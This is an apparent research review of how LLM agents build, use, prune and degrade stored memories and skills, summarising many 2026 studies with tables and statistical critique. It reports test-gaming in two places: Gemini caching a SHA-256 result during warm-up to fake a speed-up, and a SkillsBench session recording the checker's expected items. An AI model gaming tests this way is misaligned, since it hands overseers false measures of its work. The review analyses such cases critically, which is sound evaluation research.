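Across the three board games, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 points per $1,000, Opus 5 gained 233, Fable 5 gained 57 and Opus 4.8 gained 14. Fable 5 reached the highest final level despite gaining fewer points per dollar than GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. The figures depend on prices and on how much room for improvement an agent had at the start. They measure the whole process of learning, not the quality of individual entries.

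Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the games, the store and the logs to study the remaining failures. It sorted each identified failure into one of three groups: no entry covered the mistake, an entry covered it but the agent didn't use it, or the agent used the entry and still failed. It also judged how often agents used any relevant entry, including on moves that went well.

In chess, GPT-5.6 Luna used no entry on about 98% of the moves for which a relevant one existed. The share was 87% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 51% for Claude Opus 4.6, 28% for GPT-5.5, and 2–6% for Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These last four made about 0.16 identified failures per move with a relevant entry, compared with 0.38 for the others. Between 83% and 99% of their failures happened while they were using an entry that covered the mistake.

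Frequent use alone could produce that last range, so it is not clear evidence of poor entries. If an agent uses its store on 96% of moves, about 96% of its failures will happen during use even if the entries have no effect. The number of failures per relevant move is more informative than how the failures divide among the groups. As Opus 4.6 used its store more, the share of its failures that occurred despite use rose from 6.5% in the first five rounds to 52% in the last five, but failures per relevant move barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.41.

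Singh and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational. Reuse was correlated with improvement across 19 combinations of model and game, but a stronger model may be better at both using tools and playing. When an agent fails while using an entry, the entry may be bad, or the agent may have misapplied a good one. To address this, they suggest removing entries, replacing them or forcing agents to use them. They also note that their experiments don't separate the benefit of experience from that of the extra computing used to write tools.

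In the harder chess condition, GPT-5.6 Sol used stored entries on fewer than 20% of relevant moves after the first round and on at least 93% by the third, but its held-out score didn't peak until round 12. More frequent use can't explain much of a rise after round 3, so better tools are a natural explanation. However, the highest of many noisy scores can fall in any round by chance, so the timing of the peak is weak evidence of maturation. Comparing the average score over rounds 3 to 7 with the average over rounds 16 to 20 would be a better test.

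A stored entry can correct a very specific error. After a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol made an early queen move that worsened its position by about the value of a pawn, it added that exact position to a list of moves to avoid. The position came up again in a held-out game, and the agent played a different move. When Singh and colleagues removed the entry, the agent's chess program chose the bad move again, which shows that the entry had corrected the error. However, the entry helps only when that exact position recurs.

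Other entries failed to correct the error they targeted, or caused new ones. GPT-5.5 accumulated rules against an early knight capture, but the program used its list of prepared opening moves before checking those rules, so it still made the capture in round 20 and lost the game. GPT-5.6 Luna kept running out of its allowed model calls. Its notes came to include advice to play the first legal move on the list, which saves calls but gives away pieces. It still ran out of calls in some games.

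### Better behaviour without better results

The difference between correcting an error and improving a result is clearest in robotics, where researchers can watch each step of a task. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra as the controller of a simulated two-armed robot. The model uses camera images to choose where each hand should go. The benchmark has 42 tasks, scored from 0 to 100, with partial credit on many.

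The experiment compared three kinds of experience. Two came from a successful attempt at each task, selected by an expert: a set of 16 images, and a text record of positions and commands. The third was a library of routines that a second agent wrote and revised over five rounds, after watching the robot practise each task once. Only the library resembles a store that an agent builds from its own attempts. A separate model counted specific behaviours in videos of one attempt per task, but the scores come from a larger set of 111 attempts.

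| | No experience | Images | Text record | Library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handovers by way of the table | 9 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Dropped objects | 26 | 20 | 17 | 22 |
| Grasps that closed on nothing | 47 | 50 | 53 | 33 |
| Failed fine placements | 20 | 16 | 25 | 28 |
| Collisions between arms | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 38.0 | 39.9 | 35.2 | 37.0 |
| Complete successes | 31.0% | 35.8% | 29.0% | 26.3% |

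With the library, the robot closed its hand on nothing 14 fewer times, a drop of 30%, but the score didn't rise. Failed placements increased from 20 to 28. Better grasping may be part of the reason, since a robot that holds more objects has more chances to misplace them.

In one task, the robot has to flip a tile and add it to a row. One arm can't do both. Without experience, the robot never passed the tile to the other arm. With either kind of demonstration, it set the tile down in the middle of the table for the other arm to pick up. The experience had corrected the plan, but in both runs the robot knocked over the row on the final push and scored zero.

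The score differences are too small to rank the three kinds of experience. Each version ran only once on the 111 attempts, and Wang and colleagues estimate that such a score has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. One task, swapping two blocks, behaves almost exactly like the borderline tasks described earlier. Across eight layouts, the agent succeeded on four at low reasoning effort and four at medium. Moving from low to medium effort "corrected" two layouts and "broke" two, while two succeeded in both settings and two failed in both. These runs could therefore miss a moderate benefit from experience. The behaviour counts are also uncertain because they come from a single attempt at each task.

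Even without noise, correcting one error may have little effect on a long task. Suppose a task has four steps, the robot grasps the object correctly 60% of the time, and each of the other three steps succeeds 70% of the time. The whole task succeeds with probability

$$0.6 \times 0.7^3 \approx 0.21.$$

A lesson that raises the success rate for grasping to 90% removes three-quarters of the grasping errors, but it raises overall success only to 31%. If the last step works just 5% of the time, the same lesson raises overall success from 1.5% to 2.2%, which an experiment of this size couldn't detect. The entries may therefore be correcting their target errors more reliably even when the score stays flat, because another step limits overall success.

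Experience can have a much larger effect when a task depends on a single ability. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) reports that retrieved experience added 34 points to a robot agent's success rate, nearly tripling it, while the model's weights stayed the same. That comparison wasn't part of the researchers' main preregistered plan, so it needs repeating. The task also only required the robot's left hand to come within 5 centimetres of a target, so once the reach was corrected, there was no later step that could fail.

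## Removing or transferring experience in controlled comparisons

The simplest intervention is to run the same task with and without the agent's stored experience. Researchers can learn more from this than from a log because they, rather than the retrieval system, decide when the agent has the experience. If both versions use the same tasks, base model and starting point, task difficulty affects both equally.

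*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends running a memory experiment under at least three conditions: with written memory, with no memory, and with the raw trajectory from which the memory was written. Without the third condition, researchers can't tell whether a gain came from distilling the trajectory into a lesson or from having any useful text from the earlier attempt.

### Erasing experience halfway through a task

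In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up a sorting program or choosing training data for a small language model. Each task had a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. An automatic checker scored the result from 0 to 1, relative to a deliberately weak starting program and an expert's solution. The agent had to save a version of its work, called a commit, after every round of changes.

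For the erasure test, the researchers picked a point near the middle of a run and continued from the same half-finished program in two ways. One agent carried on with its full context and notes. The other started with an empty conversation and no notes. Its copy of the program also had no comments, because some models had recorded their findings there. The gain from experience is the difference between the scores of the next commits,

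$$\Delta S = S^{\text{exp}} - S^{\text{no exp}}.$$

Later commits don't count, because the second agent could by then have rediscovered what it had lost.

Across 32 usable tasks, the average gain from experience ranged from −0.013 for Kimi-K2.7-Code to +0.145 for LongCat-2.0, with Claude Opus 4.7 at +0.036. Kimi's average was negative because of a few runs in which the agent with experience committed unfinished work and scored zero. Experience helped Kimi on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10, but a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time if experience were equally likely to help or hurt. Li and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages. If the gains on individual tasks had a standard deviation of 0.3, each average would have a standard error of about 0.05. LongCat's gain would then be clearly real, but the true gains for Kimi and Opus could easily be zero.

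The paired runs also show how experience changed the next decision. On the sorting task, GPT-5.5 had learned that one method scored poorly and moved on. Without that memory, it went straight back to that method. On a cryptography task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had tried the stronger algorithm once and given up on it as slow, when the real problem was a bad implementation. The agent that remembered this attempt stayed with a weaker approach, while the one without the memory tried the stronger algorithm again, implemented it correctly and overtook the first.

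This is good evidence that experience gathered during a task affects what an agent does next. It is weaker evidence about stored entries, because the erasure also removes the agent's familiarity with its own program, and that familiarity would be useless on any other task.

### Lessons from one task applied to another

The transfer test comes closer to how a store works. Li and colleagues chose one source task from each of four categories. Each model reviewed its own best run on each source task and wrote a short file of lessons. It then attempted 19 other tasks, three times each, with only the file from the same category. Li and colleagues compared these attempts with three earlier runs on the same tasks without lessons.

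| Model | Gain in average score | Gain in best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.093 | +0.071 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.063 | +0.022 |
| GLM-5.2 | +0.040 | +0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.001 | +0.038 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.017 | +0.003 |
| LongCat-2.0 | −0.021 | −0.046 |

Kimi also improved on average, but its best runs did not. LongCat had gained the most from its own experience within a task, yet it did worst with lessons from another task. An agent can evidently make good use of what it has just learned without being able to turn it into lessons that help on other tasks.

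DeepSeek's lessons seem to have helped more by preventing zero scores than by improving runs that already worked. Their main advice was to check constraints, verify results and undo failed changes. Without lessons, 13 of its 57 runs scored zero, and with them none did. Raising those 13 scores to about 0.41 each would be enough to produce the whole average gain. One lesson file came from the task of choosing training data, where the agent had spent several rounds pursuing a promising result from a 50-example check that turned out to be noise. The file's advice was to measure the noise in an evaluation before trusting it, which is useful for almost any research task.

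Other lessons were harmful. Opus had learned to use caching, which saves results for reuse, and spent six rounds applying it to a program that compares pieces of text. Nearly all the inputs were different, so the caching only added work.

Gemini's most successful transfer was a way of cheating the test. Gemini had recorded "semantic mocking" as a transferable technique. A later task was to speed up SHA-256, a standard function that computes a short fingerprint of data. Gemini's program computed the fingerprint during the warm-up and returned the stored answer when the timed test began. The best score rose by 0.620, although the function was no faster. Without that task, Gemini's average gain in best score would have been about −0.03 instead of +0.003. Ranking entries by later scores would place this one among the best in the store.

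The form of the experience also mattered. For Opus, GPT-5.5 and GLM, written lessons raised the average score by 0.035, while access to the complete files from the source task lowered it by 0.007. In the earlier experiment, agents that kept raw trajectories did better than those that kept written lessons, but a model turned the trajectories into guidance for each new task. Here the agent received only the location and structure of the files and had to decide for itself what to read. Both results suggest that a raw record has to be turned into lessons or guidance before an agent can use it well.

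Li and colleagues also had GLM and LongCat swap lessons. The table shows the gain in average score.

| Model using the lessons | Lessons written by GLM | Lessons written by LongCat |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | +0.040 | −0.012 |
| LongCat-2.0 | −0.049 | −0.021 |

Each model did better with its own lessons than with the other's, whereas both should have done better with GLM's if GLM simply wrote better lessons. Li and colleagues conclude that experience works best for the model that produced it. This is reasonable, but it rests on two models and 19 tasks, and LongCat would have done even better with no lessons. If the finding holds up, replacing an agent's base model could make its stored experience less useful, even if the store itself stays the same.

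These experiments test a single transfer from one source task. Li and colleagues also used the earlier runs to select target tasks, dropping any on which at least one model averaged 0.95 or more. This slightly favours the lessons, because a model that did badly by chance in those runs would tend to improve even without them.

### Skills written by agents and by people

*Knowledge or Calculator?* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) compared agent-written and human-written skills on 12 kinds of investment task, such as building a portfolio or checking it against a client's rules. In one condition, the agent had to write its own skills before answering. In another, it was given curated skills, which people had written in advance. The curated skills included both documents and tested programs, so two further conditions provided each separately. The averages cover eight models and 5,280 attempts per condition.

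| Condition | Mean score | Difference from no skills | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 0.366 | | |
| Self-written skills | 0.371 | +0.005 | −0.002 to +0.011 |
| Curated skills | 0.528 | +0.162 | +0.152 to +0.171 |
| Curated documents only | 0.422 | +0.056 | |
| Programs only | 0.561 | +0.195 | |

The gap between self-written and curated skills is 0.157, but most of it comes from the programs. Between the documents alone, the gap is 0.051. About two-fifths of the 0.051 comes from one kind of task, identifying a portfolio's risks, where the curated document lists the exact labels that the scoring program accepts. Even an agent with good lessons couldn't be expected to guess those labels.

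The self-writing agents also had less time for the task, because they had to write skills, reread them and answer within 12 turns. They used about twice as many tokens as agents without skills. In a smaller follow-up with four models, which removed a length limit on the documents the agent could read, self-written skills raised the score by 0.039, with an interval of 0.015 to 0.064. Human-written documents were still better by 0.066.

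*SkillsBench* (2026) reports a much worse result for self-written skills. The benchmark has 87 tasks from fields such as science, finance and software. The agent wrote the skills in one session, then attempted the task with them in a new session.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
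| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

An audit of selected runs found several reasons for the losses. On one task, Claude Code spent so long writing skills that it never produced the required file. On another, the first session recorded that a 3D scan used millimetres and built a conversion into its program. The second session ran the program without questioning it and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The benchmark's checker later changed to accept the millimetre reading as well. The clearest success was not good evidence of learning either, because the first session had worked inside the test environment and its skill listed the exact items that the checker would look for.

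The audit doesn't explain all the losses. In 10 of the 12 audited trajectories from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, read or mentioned the skills in the second session. An agent that ignores its skills should do about as well as one that has none, yet both agents scored more than 11 points lower. A few missing runs can't account for a gap that large. Agents may have read the skills more often in runs outside the audit, which focused on extreme cases, but the two conditions may also have differed in some other way.

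*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites results from an earlier version of the benchmark, in which self-written skills lowered scores by an average of only 1.3 points. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that some tasks had new instructions, skills or environments, and warns against comparing scores across versions, so the change in the average loss isn't a trend.

Neither study tests experience. In SkillsBench, the first session had instructions not to solve the task, and in the investment study the agent wrote its skills before answering, so the skills contain what a model expects to be useful, uncorrected by any attempt. Bek and colleagues note that self-written skills may still help if agents keep them, test them and correct them over many tasks, which their benchmark doesn't examine. At most, these results show the starting quality of an agent's writing, like the 0.6 in the feedback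 model described earlier, but not whether that quality then rises.

### Selecting the best examples

In an early experiment, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) compared keeping all of an agent's successful experience with selecting the best of it (*Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*). They gave the agent a few human-written examples and added the full trajectory of every training task it solved. They tested it on ALFWorld, the simulated household; InterCode-SQL, where the agent queries databases; and Wordcraft, where it combines elements to make new ones.

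The researchers then tried two kinds of selection. To choose better stores, they ran five agents in parallel and periodically replaced the worst-performing store with a copy of the best. To choose better single examples, they gave every trajectory $\tau$ a score,

$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i o_i\, f_i(\tau)}{\sum_i f_i(\tau)},$$

where $o_i$ is 1 if the agent solved task $i$ and 0 if it failed, and $f_i(\tau)$ is the number of times the system retrieved $\tau$ during that task. For each training task, they kept only the highest-scoring successful trajectory from any of the five stores.

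| Store | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written examples only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| All successes added | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| Best stores | 91% | 78% | 64% |
| Best single examples | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| Both kinds of selection | 93% | 82% | 69% |

Adding every success to the store produced most of the improvement on ALFWorld, and on the other two benchmarks it contributed more than selection did. Selecting better stores made little difference by itself. Selecting better individual examples helped most on Wordcraft, where it added a further 8 points.

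Some of those 8 points may come from the selected store covering more training tasks. An agent working alone can store examples only from tasks it solved itself, while the selected store could draw on any task that at least one of five agents had solved. On Wordcraft's test tasks, an agent with only the human-written examples solved 55% in one attempt and 72% in at least one of five attempts. If the rates on training tasks were similar, the selected store covered considerably more tasks than a single agent's store.

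Sarukkai and colleagues also ran a comparison that avoids this problem. They built one store from the highest-scoring trajectory for each training task and another from the lowest-scoring one. Both stores cover the same tasks with the same number of examples, so differences in coverage or volume can't explain the results. The higher-scoring examples led to more success at every store size on ALFWorld and Wordcraft, but only at small store sizes on InterCode-SQL. This is some of the clearest evidence that the quality of stored experience matters separately from its amount, even among successful trajectories.

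The score comes from retrieval logs, so task difficulty can distort it as it distorts ReMe's utility score. The distortion is probably smaller here because the competing examples all come from the same training task and should be retrieved for similar later tasks. The scores also need a lot of data. After 100 training tasks on ALFWorld, the agent succeeded 84% of the time using all its past successes and 81% using both kinds of selection. Using both was better only after 3,500 tasks, by 93% to 89%.

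### Testing entries before admitting them

Newer methods often test an entry before adding it to the store. The system runs the agent on a set of tasks with and without a proposed change to the store, and accepts the change only if the agent does better with it. *SkillOpt* (2026) applies such a test, often called a gate, to a single skill document that a language model repeatedly edits. The agent's own model stays fixed. The final documents are under 2,000 tokens and contain only one to four accepted edits.

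Unlike a fixed admission standard, this kind of gate requires each change to beat the current version, so the standard rises whenever the document improves. Since there is only one document, a growing number of entries can't explain the gain. If the tests are reliable, an accepted edit is direct evidence that a stored entry has improved. The small number of accepted edits suggests that most of the available improvement came in a few steps.

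The tests can be misleading when they use only the total score. If a worthless edit randomly changes the results of 20 tasks, each as likely to improve as to get worse, the total score will rise about 41% of the time and the edit will pass the gate. *SAGE* (2026) criticises SkillOpt's gate for this reason and proposes a stricter one. Like McNemar's test, the stricter gate compares the number of tasks the edit fixed with the number it broke, and it accepts the edit only if chance alone would be unlikely to produce the difference.

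With a 5% threshold, a test of this kind would require at least 15 improvements among the 20 changed tasks. It would accept the worthless edit about 2% of the time, but it would also reject many good edits. An edit that gives each changed task a 70% chance of improving would pass the simple gate 95% of the time and this stricter test only 42% of the time. Reducing both kinds of mistake requires testing on more tasks.

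*Prompt2Skill* (2026) makes a similar paired comparison but uses new tasks in every round. If a system judges every edit on the same tasks, it may gradually collect edits that suit those particular tasks. For the same reason, the tasks that a gate uses can't fairly measure the final store.

*SkillGLoW* (2026) tested each proposed change to its store and used a gate to keep whichever version scored higher. Over 12 runs, the gate accepted 19 changes and rejected 7. By the final round, the gated store had gained an average of 14.7 points, against 9.6 for that round's proposals without the gate. This comparison needed no separate control run because every proposal had already been tested. But choosing the higher-scoring version makes the gated store look better on those same scores, even if the differences are partly luck. The order of the decisions is more informative. On software repair, the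 gate accepted the first round of changes for all three models and rejected the second round for all three, so more experience didn't lead to better proposals there.

A gate also tests entries only on the kinds of task it uses. *GRASP* (2026) added the same gate to five other methods for agents that work with medical records. All five improved on tasks like those in the gate, by 1.6 to 15.0 points. On a different kind of task, the average change was −0.1 points, and no method's change was larger than the normal variation between runs. With the same gate, GRASP's own method gained 33.3 and 23.7 points on the two kinds of task. *GRASP* attributes this to the gate working best when the store has a limited size and the agent can edit old entries.

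Strict admission may matter less if a system keeps checking entries after it admits them. *FlowEvo* (2026) sometimes withholds a skill during later tasks and compares the results with and without it. With looser admission rules, its success on ALFWorld fell by only 1.5 to 1.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Comparing results with and without a skill accounts for differences in task difficulty better than counting successes does, but it needs enough data. In one case, the system retired a skill after 2 successes in 14 attempts with it and 1 in 3 without it. If the single success without the skill had been a failure, the comparison would have favoured keeping the skill.

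Adding unchecked entries can hurt an agent's performance. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026), adding every proposed skill made the agent much worse than it was with a fixed library. When new skills had to run and pass review by a second model, the agent did only slightly better with the growing library (60.3%) than with the fixed one (59.3%). The method also trains the agent's model, so these results may not apply to agents whose weights stay fixed.

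### Some experience against none

Most of these designs compare an agent that has experience with one that has none. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), a typical example, the agent solved 64 of 100 repeated tasks at the first attempt when it could carry memory from one version of a task to the next, and 48 when it treated each version separately. The gain is substantial, but useful entries of constant quality could also produce it.

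Comparing an agent that has stored experience with one that has none also doesn't show which part of the experience helped. Adding a skill lengthens the agent's instructions and may change how it works, whatever the skill contains. *SkillsBench* recommends comparing skills with irrelevant text of the same length. This control would also improve the transfer test.

Few studies vary the age of the experience. Sarukkai and colleagues' best and worst stores have equal size and coverage, as a fair comparison requires, but the researchers sorted the examples by usefulness rather than by when the agent produced them. Li and colleagues erased experience near the middle of each run. Erasing it later would test a more experienced agent but would also remove more notes, so age and volume would change together.

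*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) reviewed 124 papers and found that benchmarks often report only final performance, with little about how a library changed before that point.

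## What happens over long runs, repeated runs and shuffled tasks

Comparing an agent's performance with and without its stored experience shows the store's effect at only one moment. The same store might help after 20 tasks and do harm after 200, and a second run of the same agent might build a very different store. To detect these differences, researchers have to follow stores over many tasks, repeat the whole run, and change the order of the tasks.

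### Stores that decline as a model rewrites them

The most extensive evidence of decline comes from *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, which tested methods that update an agent's lessons after every task or small batch of tasks. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 updates, then fell until the run ended at 100. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent using the Agent Workflow Memory method succeeded on 64% of 50 held-out tasks when its workflows came from 8 examples. With 128 examples, it succeeded on 20%, the same as an agent with no memory.

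One workflow caused part of the decline on WebShop. It led the agent to click through page after page of search results instead of buying anything, and the success rate rose when the researchers removed it. A single bad addition can therefore cause part of a decline that looks like a general worsening of the stored experience.

The most striking result uses puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, where the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. GPT-5.4 solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. It then went through the same 19 ten times, revising its lessons after each puzzle with the correct solution in view. By the end it solved only 10 of them, or 53%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but its figure shows 53% as the success rate.)

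The starting point of 100% makes the fall look larger than it was. The researchers chose these puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved them, and some of those successes were probably luck. They later ran the experiment ten times on a wider set of 33 puzzles, each of which the model solved at least half the time without memory. Its average on them was 58.5%. If the original 19 are among the 33 and the model could solve them every time, the other 14 would have averaged about 2%, which is impossible because the model had to solve each puzzle at least half the time for it to be included.

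The wider set gives a better picture of the decline. The last column follows from the other two.

| Store | Average success | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs | Average success on those puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 | 58.5% |
| After one pass | 55.1% | 22 | 83% |
| After ten passes | 38.5% | 20 | 64% |

The average barely changed after one pass, even though the agent now solved two-thirds of the puzzles much more reliably and never solved the remaining third. Nine more passes lowered the average by 17 points, while the standard deviation between runs was about 5 points. Those passes added no new tasks and only gave the model more chances to rewrite its lessons, so the drop is strong evidence that rewriting made the store worse.

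More capable agents also declined from their best scores. The researchers let a general coding agent freely inspect, revise and delete its own memory, and tested it on 50 puzzles with four base models.

| Base model | No memory | Highest score (updates so far) | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% (32) | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% (64) | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% (64) | 22% |
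| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% (128) | 18% |

Comparing the last score with the highest one exaggerates decline, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. If an agent's ability never changed and its scores on eight tests had a standard deviation of 4 points (typical of the repeated runs in this study), the last score would be about 6 points below the best on average. The 22-point falls of GLM and DeepSeek are too large to explain this way, but the other two falls are less certain. Sonnet also finished 8 points above its score without memory. The same bias affects the study's finding that seven published memory systems each ended below their peak in at least one setting.

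Some stores improve as they grow. With GPT-5.4 and an update after every puzzle, average success on new puzzles fell from 51.8% after 100 puzzles to 43.2% after 400. With one update for every 32 puzzles, it rose from 56.2% to 59.0% over the same period. An agent without memory scored 38.6%. Fewer, larger updates gave the model more examples to compare each time and fewer opportunities to distort old lessons.

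The length of the agent's instructions isn't a likely cause. When the researchers padded the instructions with other puzzles to about 790,000 tokens instead of about 99,000, GPT-5.4's success rate fell by 3.6 points and GPT-5.5's by 2.2.

### How rewriting damages lessons

One cause is that the model grouped puzzles wrongly. Each puzzle combines a rule for choosing objects, such as picking the largest one or those inside a frame, with an operation, such as recolouring or mirroring them. The rule for choosing objects determines which of six families the puzzle belongs to. When the model could keep raw examples, it eventually held examples from all six families, but this took 71 updates and 568 puzzles. When it had to write lessons after every eight puzzles, it often merged puzzles from different families.

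In the worst case, wrong grouping left GPT-5.4's store with a single entry for all 19 puzzles after 190 updates. The entry was an instruction to find the frame, keep the objects inside it and hollow them out. A later puzzle required erasing every object of one colour. Without memory, the model produced the right output for all ten test grids. With the entry in its context, it looked for a frame and got all ten wrong.

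Rewriting can also remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. In one test, GPT-5.4 wrote ten entries about household tasks in ALFWorld, and the weaker GPT-5-nano then rewrote the store 200 times. With the original entries, an agent using a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded on 41 of 48 tasks. With the final store it succeeded on 22, close to its 19 without memory. Early entries had explained that cooling or cleaning an object usually takes fewer steps than heating it. By the end this distinction was gone, many entries repeated the same general advice about searching, and two were identical. (A decline from such a good start is also what the feedback model described earlier predicts when a weaker writer takes over.)

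Similar losses appeared when one store served many tasks. In a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, the researchers compared a store built from all tasks so far with a fresh store for each task. A language model judged that the cumulative store gathered overgeneralised entries at about five times the rate of the fresh stores, and worthless entries at about twenty times the rate. The agent's total score was also 203 points lower with the cumulative store.

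The third cause is overfitting, in which lessons fit the particular examples too closely. When the agent repeatedly received puzzles from one family, it continued to solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations. A narrow stream of puzzles can also make a lesson too vague. One entry initially described finding the object with the "max size". After 50 rewrites it referred only to a "numeric attribute" and no longer mentioned size, which a solver needed to know.

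To find out which part of an update causes the harm, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could see and change when it updated its store after each puzzle.

| What the model could do at each update | Success after 400 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add or delete entries | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
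| Keep the correct solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The table suggests that the influence of old entries on new ones did more damage than rewriting, which the researchers call the most damaging step. Preventing rewriting raised success by 7 points, about the standard deviation between runs of the default version. Hiding the old entries raised it by another 20. The puzzles and their correct solutions were the same in every version, so this second gain shows that the error-carrying loop operates when entries are written. It is also evidence that the quality of a fixed model's entries depends on what is already in the store.

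Some of the 20 points may come from the hidden version having more entries. A model that can't see its old entries can't avoid duplicating them, so it writes more. With updates after every eight puzzles, the hidden version accumulated nearly five times as many entries and eventually overflowed the agent's context. Hiding the store also stopped helping at that batch size. The hidden version's success rate was slightly lower at both points where the researchers could compare the two.

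### Separate records against merged lessons

The last row of the table supports keeping trajectories. A record of one attempt ties each action to the situation in which it worked, and a bad record can't corrupt the others. The agent can also look for a pattern once it has a particular task, instead of relying on one that a model extracted beforehand.

On ALFWorld, separate records did better than merged lessons over four repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini. Success was 52% without memory, 69% with workflows and 75% with ACE, a method that maintains a playbook of advice. It was 91% with the full set of records and 77% with only 16. The advantage over ACE therefore came largely from the number of records the agent could read. On AppWorld, the results were mixed. ACE reached 74% with Claude Haiku 4.5, while no selection of records did better than 70%.

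These records weren't entirely raw either. For ALFWorld, a model had rewritten each trajectory as a description of the situation, a cleaned-up series of steps and some guidelines. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against distilling a lesson from one attempt, and mainly supports keeping those lessons separate instead of repeatedly merging them.

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for separate records in agents that make 50 or 100 attempts at one research problem. One version of the agent kept a short digest of every attempt and could open the full record when needed. Another merged all older attempts into a running summary. Both used about 12,100 tokens of context on average. Compared with an agent that dropped its oldest attempts, the digests improved scores by 8.6% on average and the running summary by 0.3%. The digest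 version scored highest in all six combinations of model and benchmark.

An agent can't keep every record indefinitely, because the store would keep growing. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Disuse*, describe a compromise called Hippocam. It repeatedly summarises older parts of the agent's history but keeps the original messages, and the agent can open a summary to recover its details. On questions about facts that had changed during a long text, accuracy was 41% when the agent could open summaries and 27% when it could not. The summaries were the same in both conditions, so the difference shows how much useful detail they had left out.

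### Following single entries

Hippocam also has the clearest published examples of entries improving through revision. One began as an instruction to use a desk lamp to examine a particular object in ALFWorld. The entry gained confirmations as the agent succeeded with other objects and differently worded tasks, and a later version dropped the list of objects and stated the lesson generally. In another case, the agent had used up its 30 actions looking for an apple and a potato. After it found the same kinds of object in later tasks, the entry was revised to attribute the early failures to the number of actions searching takes.

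These revisions are based on evidence, unlike those that only make a lesson more abstract. The apple and potato entry is an especially useful example because later searches corrected the interpretation of earlier ones. But the published versions are abridged and partly paraphrased, and Zeng and colleagues didn't test whether the revised entries led to more successes than the originals.

They also tracked revisions more systematically on ToolBench, where the agent chooses among 50 software services and then sees the correct answer. Each time Hippocam re-summarised its history, they checked what had happened to every item of knowledge. The table covers items that name a service. An item counts as used if, between summaries, a task concerned that service or the agent called it.

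| Use since the last summary | Unchanged | Information added | Specific value changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detected use | 95.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Used, and the agent's call was correct | 57.0% | 28.4% | 0.3% |
| Used, and the correct call was different | 68.3% | 11.7% | 3.4% |

Specific values changed about ten times as often after a wrong call as after a correct one. The full analysis covers 3,086 transitions from one summary to the next, so it is more informative than two chosen examples. Still, a task about a service brings new information about that service whether or not the agent relied on the stored item. The table also doesn't show whether the changes were improvements, and the rewritten puzzle lessons show that a change can be for the worse even when the correct answer is available.

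One of those lessons shows why a trace needs the versions between the first and the last. The first version covered puzzles that kept only the objects inside a frame, and it included instructions for mirroring those objects when necessary. A later version dropped the mirroring and added recolouring. The final version dropped the recolouring and added moving the objects. Each later version was clear, specific and suited to the latest puzzles, but it had lost something that earlier puzzles required. An expert who rated the versions one at a time might see no decline.

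ReasoningBank's example of a strategy that "matures" is weaker evidence than any of these, because its stages are separate entries. Someone had to judge which entries were related, and a different choice could have shown a different progression.

A single trace can establish that a certain kind of change happens and suggest how, but it can't show how common the change is. Suppose a model revises each of a store's 100 entries four times, and every revision is equally likely to improve or damage the entry. By chance, about six entries will improve at every step, which is enough for several persuasive case studies from a store that isn't improving. About six others will get worse at every step, so traces of decay can mislead in the same way. A fair test would choose the entries to trace at random.

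### Whether pruning helps

Tam and colleagues tested a rule that deletes a skill once the agent has gone five attempts without choosing it. In one set of runs, the agent used the model gpt-oss-120b to build machine-learning solutions for ten data-science competitions. A submission that does nothing scores 0, and one that reaches the gold-medal threshold scores 100.

| Management of the skill library | Skills at the end | Score |
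|---|---|---|
| None | 312 | 70.5 |
| Delete unused skills | 31 | 73.8 |
| Turn proven skills into permanent rules | 330 | 73.6 |

Deleting nine-tenths of the library evidently did no harm, and the score rose slightly. But the version with permanent rules gained almost as much while keeping 330 skills, so a small library isn't necessary for a gain of this size. Deletion also improved the score in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.0% to 6.8%. Merging similar skills improved it by 2.2% on average, compared with 4.1% for deletion. Tam and colleagues suggest that merging can weaken a skill's conditions of use or its technical details, which matches the damage seen in the puzzle lessons.

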